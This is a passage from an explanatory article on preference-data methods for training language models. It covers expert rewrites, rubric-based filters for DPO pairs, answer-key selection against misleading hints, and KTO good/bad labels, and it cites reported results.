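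The dataset has 5,386 pairs from 2,243 prompts. Experts wrote the accepted response in 91.0% of the pairs, although some of these responses are lightly edited model text. For about a third of the prompts, experts rejected three responses, which was normally every response they had seen. Discarding prompts without an acceptable response would have removed all of these prompts.

The benefit of the preference pairs is uncertain. The researchers first trained a model to imitate about 2,800 responses that the experts had written or approved. The three scholars preferred this model to the ordinary one in 51.3% of judgments and the ordinary one in 14.4%. Adding the preference pairs made much less difference. The scholars preferred the model trained on both in 28.0% of judgments and the imitation-only model in 20.9%, a gap that was not statistically significant.

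The pairs made up only about 3% of the preference data in that training run, so a large effect would have been surprising. The model had also already learned by imitating similar responses. For prompts where every model fails, most of the benefit may come from giving the model a good response to imitate.

Rewriting has drawbacks. The work took seven experts about a year. Also, when people write most of the accepted responses and models write all the rejected ones, a model can learn to tell the two apart by style. It may then learn the experts' phrasing more readily than their judgment. Editing only what is wrong with a model's response should reduce this problem. For example, an editor could fix the French letter by correcting one date.

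### Requiring a minimum standard

Developers can also keep a pair only if the chosen response passes a test on its own. *Visual Preference Optimization with Rubric Rewards* (Yu, Hong et al., 2026) applied such a rule to questions about images. Language models first wrote a checklist of essential and additional points for each question. The model being trained then wrote several responses. Another model graded each response three times, giving full, partial or no credit on every point, and the researchers took the median.

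A pair had to satisfy three main conditions:

1. The chosen response gets full credit on the essential points, with at most one partial credit.
2. The rejected response fails at least one essential point, or gets only partial credit on at least two.
3. The difference between their total scores exceeds a set margin.

The first condition rules out pairs in which both responses are bad, and the second rules out ties between good responses. A margin alone would let through a pair in which both responses are bad but one is worse.

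Across three tests of reading diagrams and charts and reasoning about images, DPO on the selected pairs raised the average score from 81.14 to 82.69. DPO on pairs selected by outcome, presumably by whether the final answer was right, lowered it to 75.82. That selection method may also have required the chosen response to be correct, so the experiment probably compares a detailed standard with a crude one. It doesn't show what would have happened without any standard, and no person judged the responses.

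For questions with known answers, an answer key can serve as the standard. *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization* (Sun, Chow and colleagues, 2026) describes an attempt to stop models from following misleading hints. The researchers looked for questions that a model answered correctly by itself but wrongly after a hint, and paired the wrong response with a correct one. For a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, the share of correct answers that a misleading hint overturned fell from 35.0% to 16.3%.

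Both methods normally need the model to produce a good response by itself, so they leave out prompts that it always gets wrong. Sun and colleagues partly solved this problem. When the model's ordinary response wasn't good enough, they gave it a note to help it produce a correct one, then left the note out of the training prompt. This let the model supply its own good example without an expert, at least where someone already knew the answer.

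### Labelling each response good or bad

Another option is to give up pairs and label each response good or bad. Kahneman-Tversky optimization (KTO) trains on such labels. It makes good responses more likely and bad ones less likely, relative to the frozen copy of the model. It compares each response's change in likelihood with a baseline for how far the model has drifted overall. Responses near that baseline affect training most, and those far from it have little effect. Developers can weight good and bad labels differently if one kind is much more common.

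With KTO, a both-bad pair becomes two examples of what to avoid, so annotators don't have to pick a winner and developers can keep the prompt. But the labels depend on each annotator's threshold for an acceptable response. A strict annotator and a lenient one could push the model in opposite directions on the same response, even if they ranked every pair identically. The labels also lose any difference between two bad responses, so a route that is nearly the shortest counts the same as one twice as long.

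In the joke example, KTO would make the model less likely to bring up the Eight Immortals or to ask which words sound alike. Neither labeled response is acceptable, so the model would have to learn from other examples to say that it now sees the pun.
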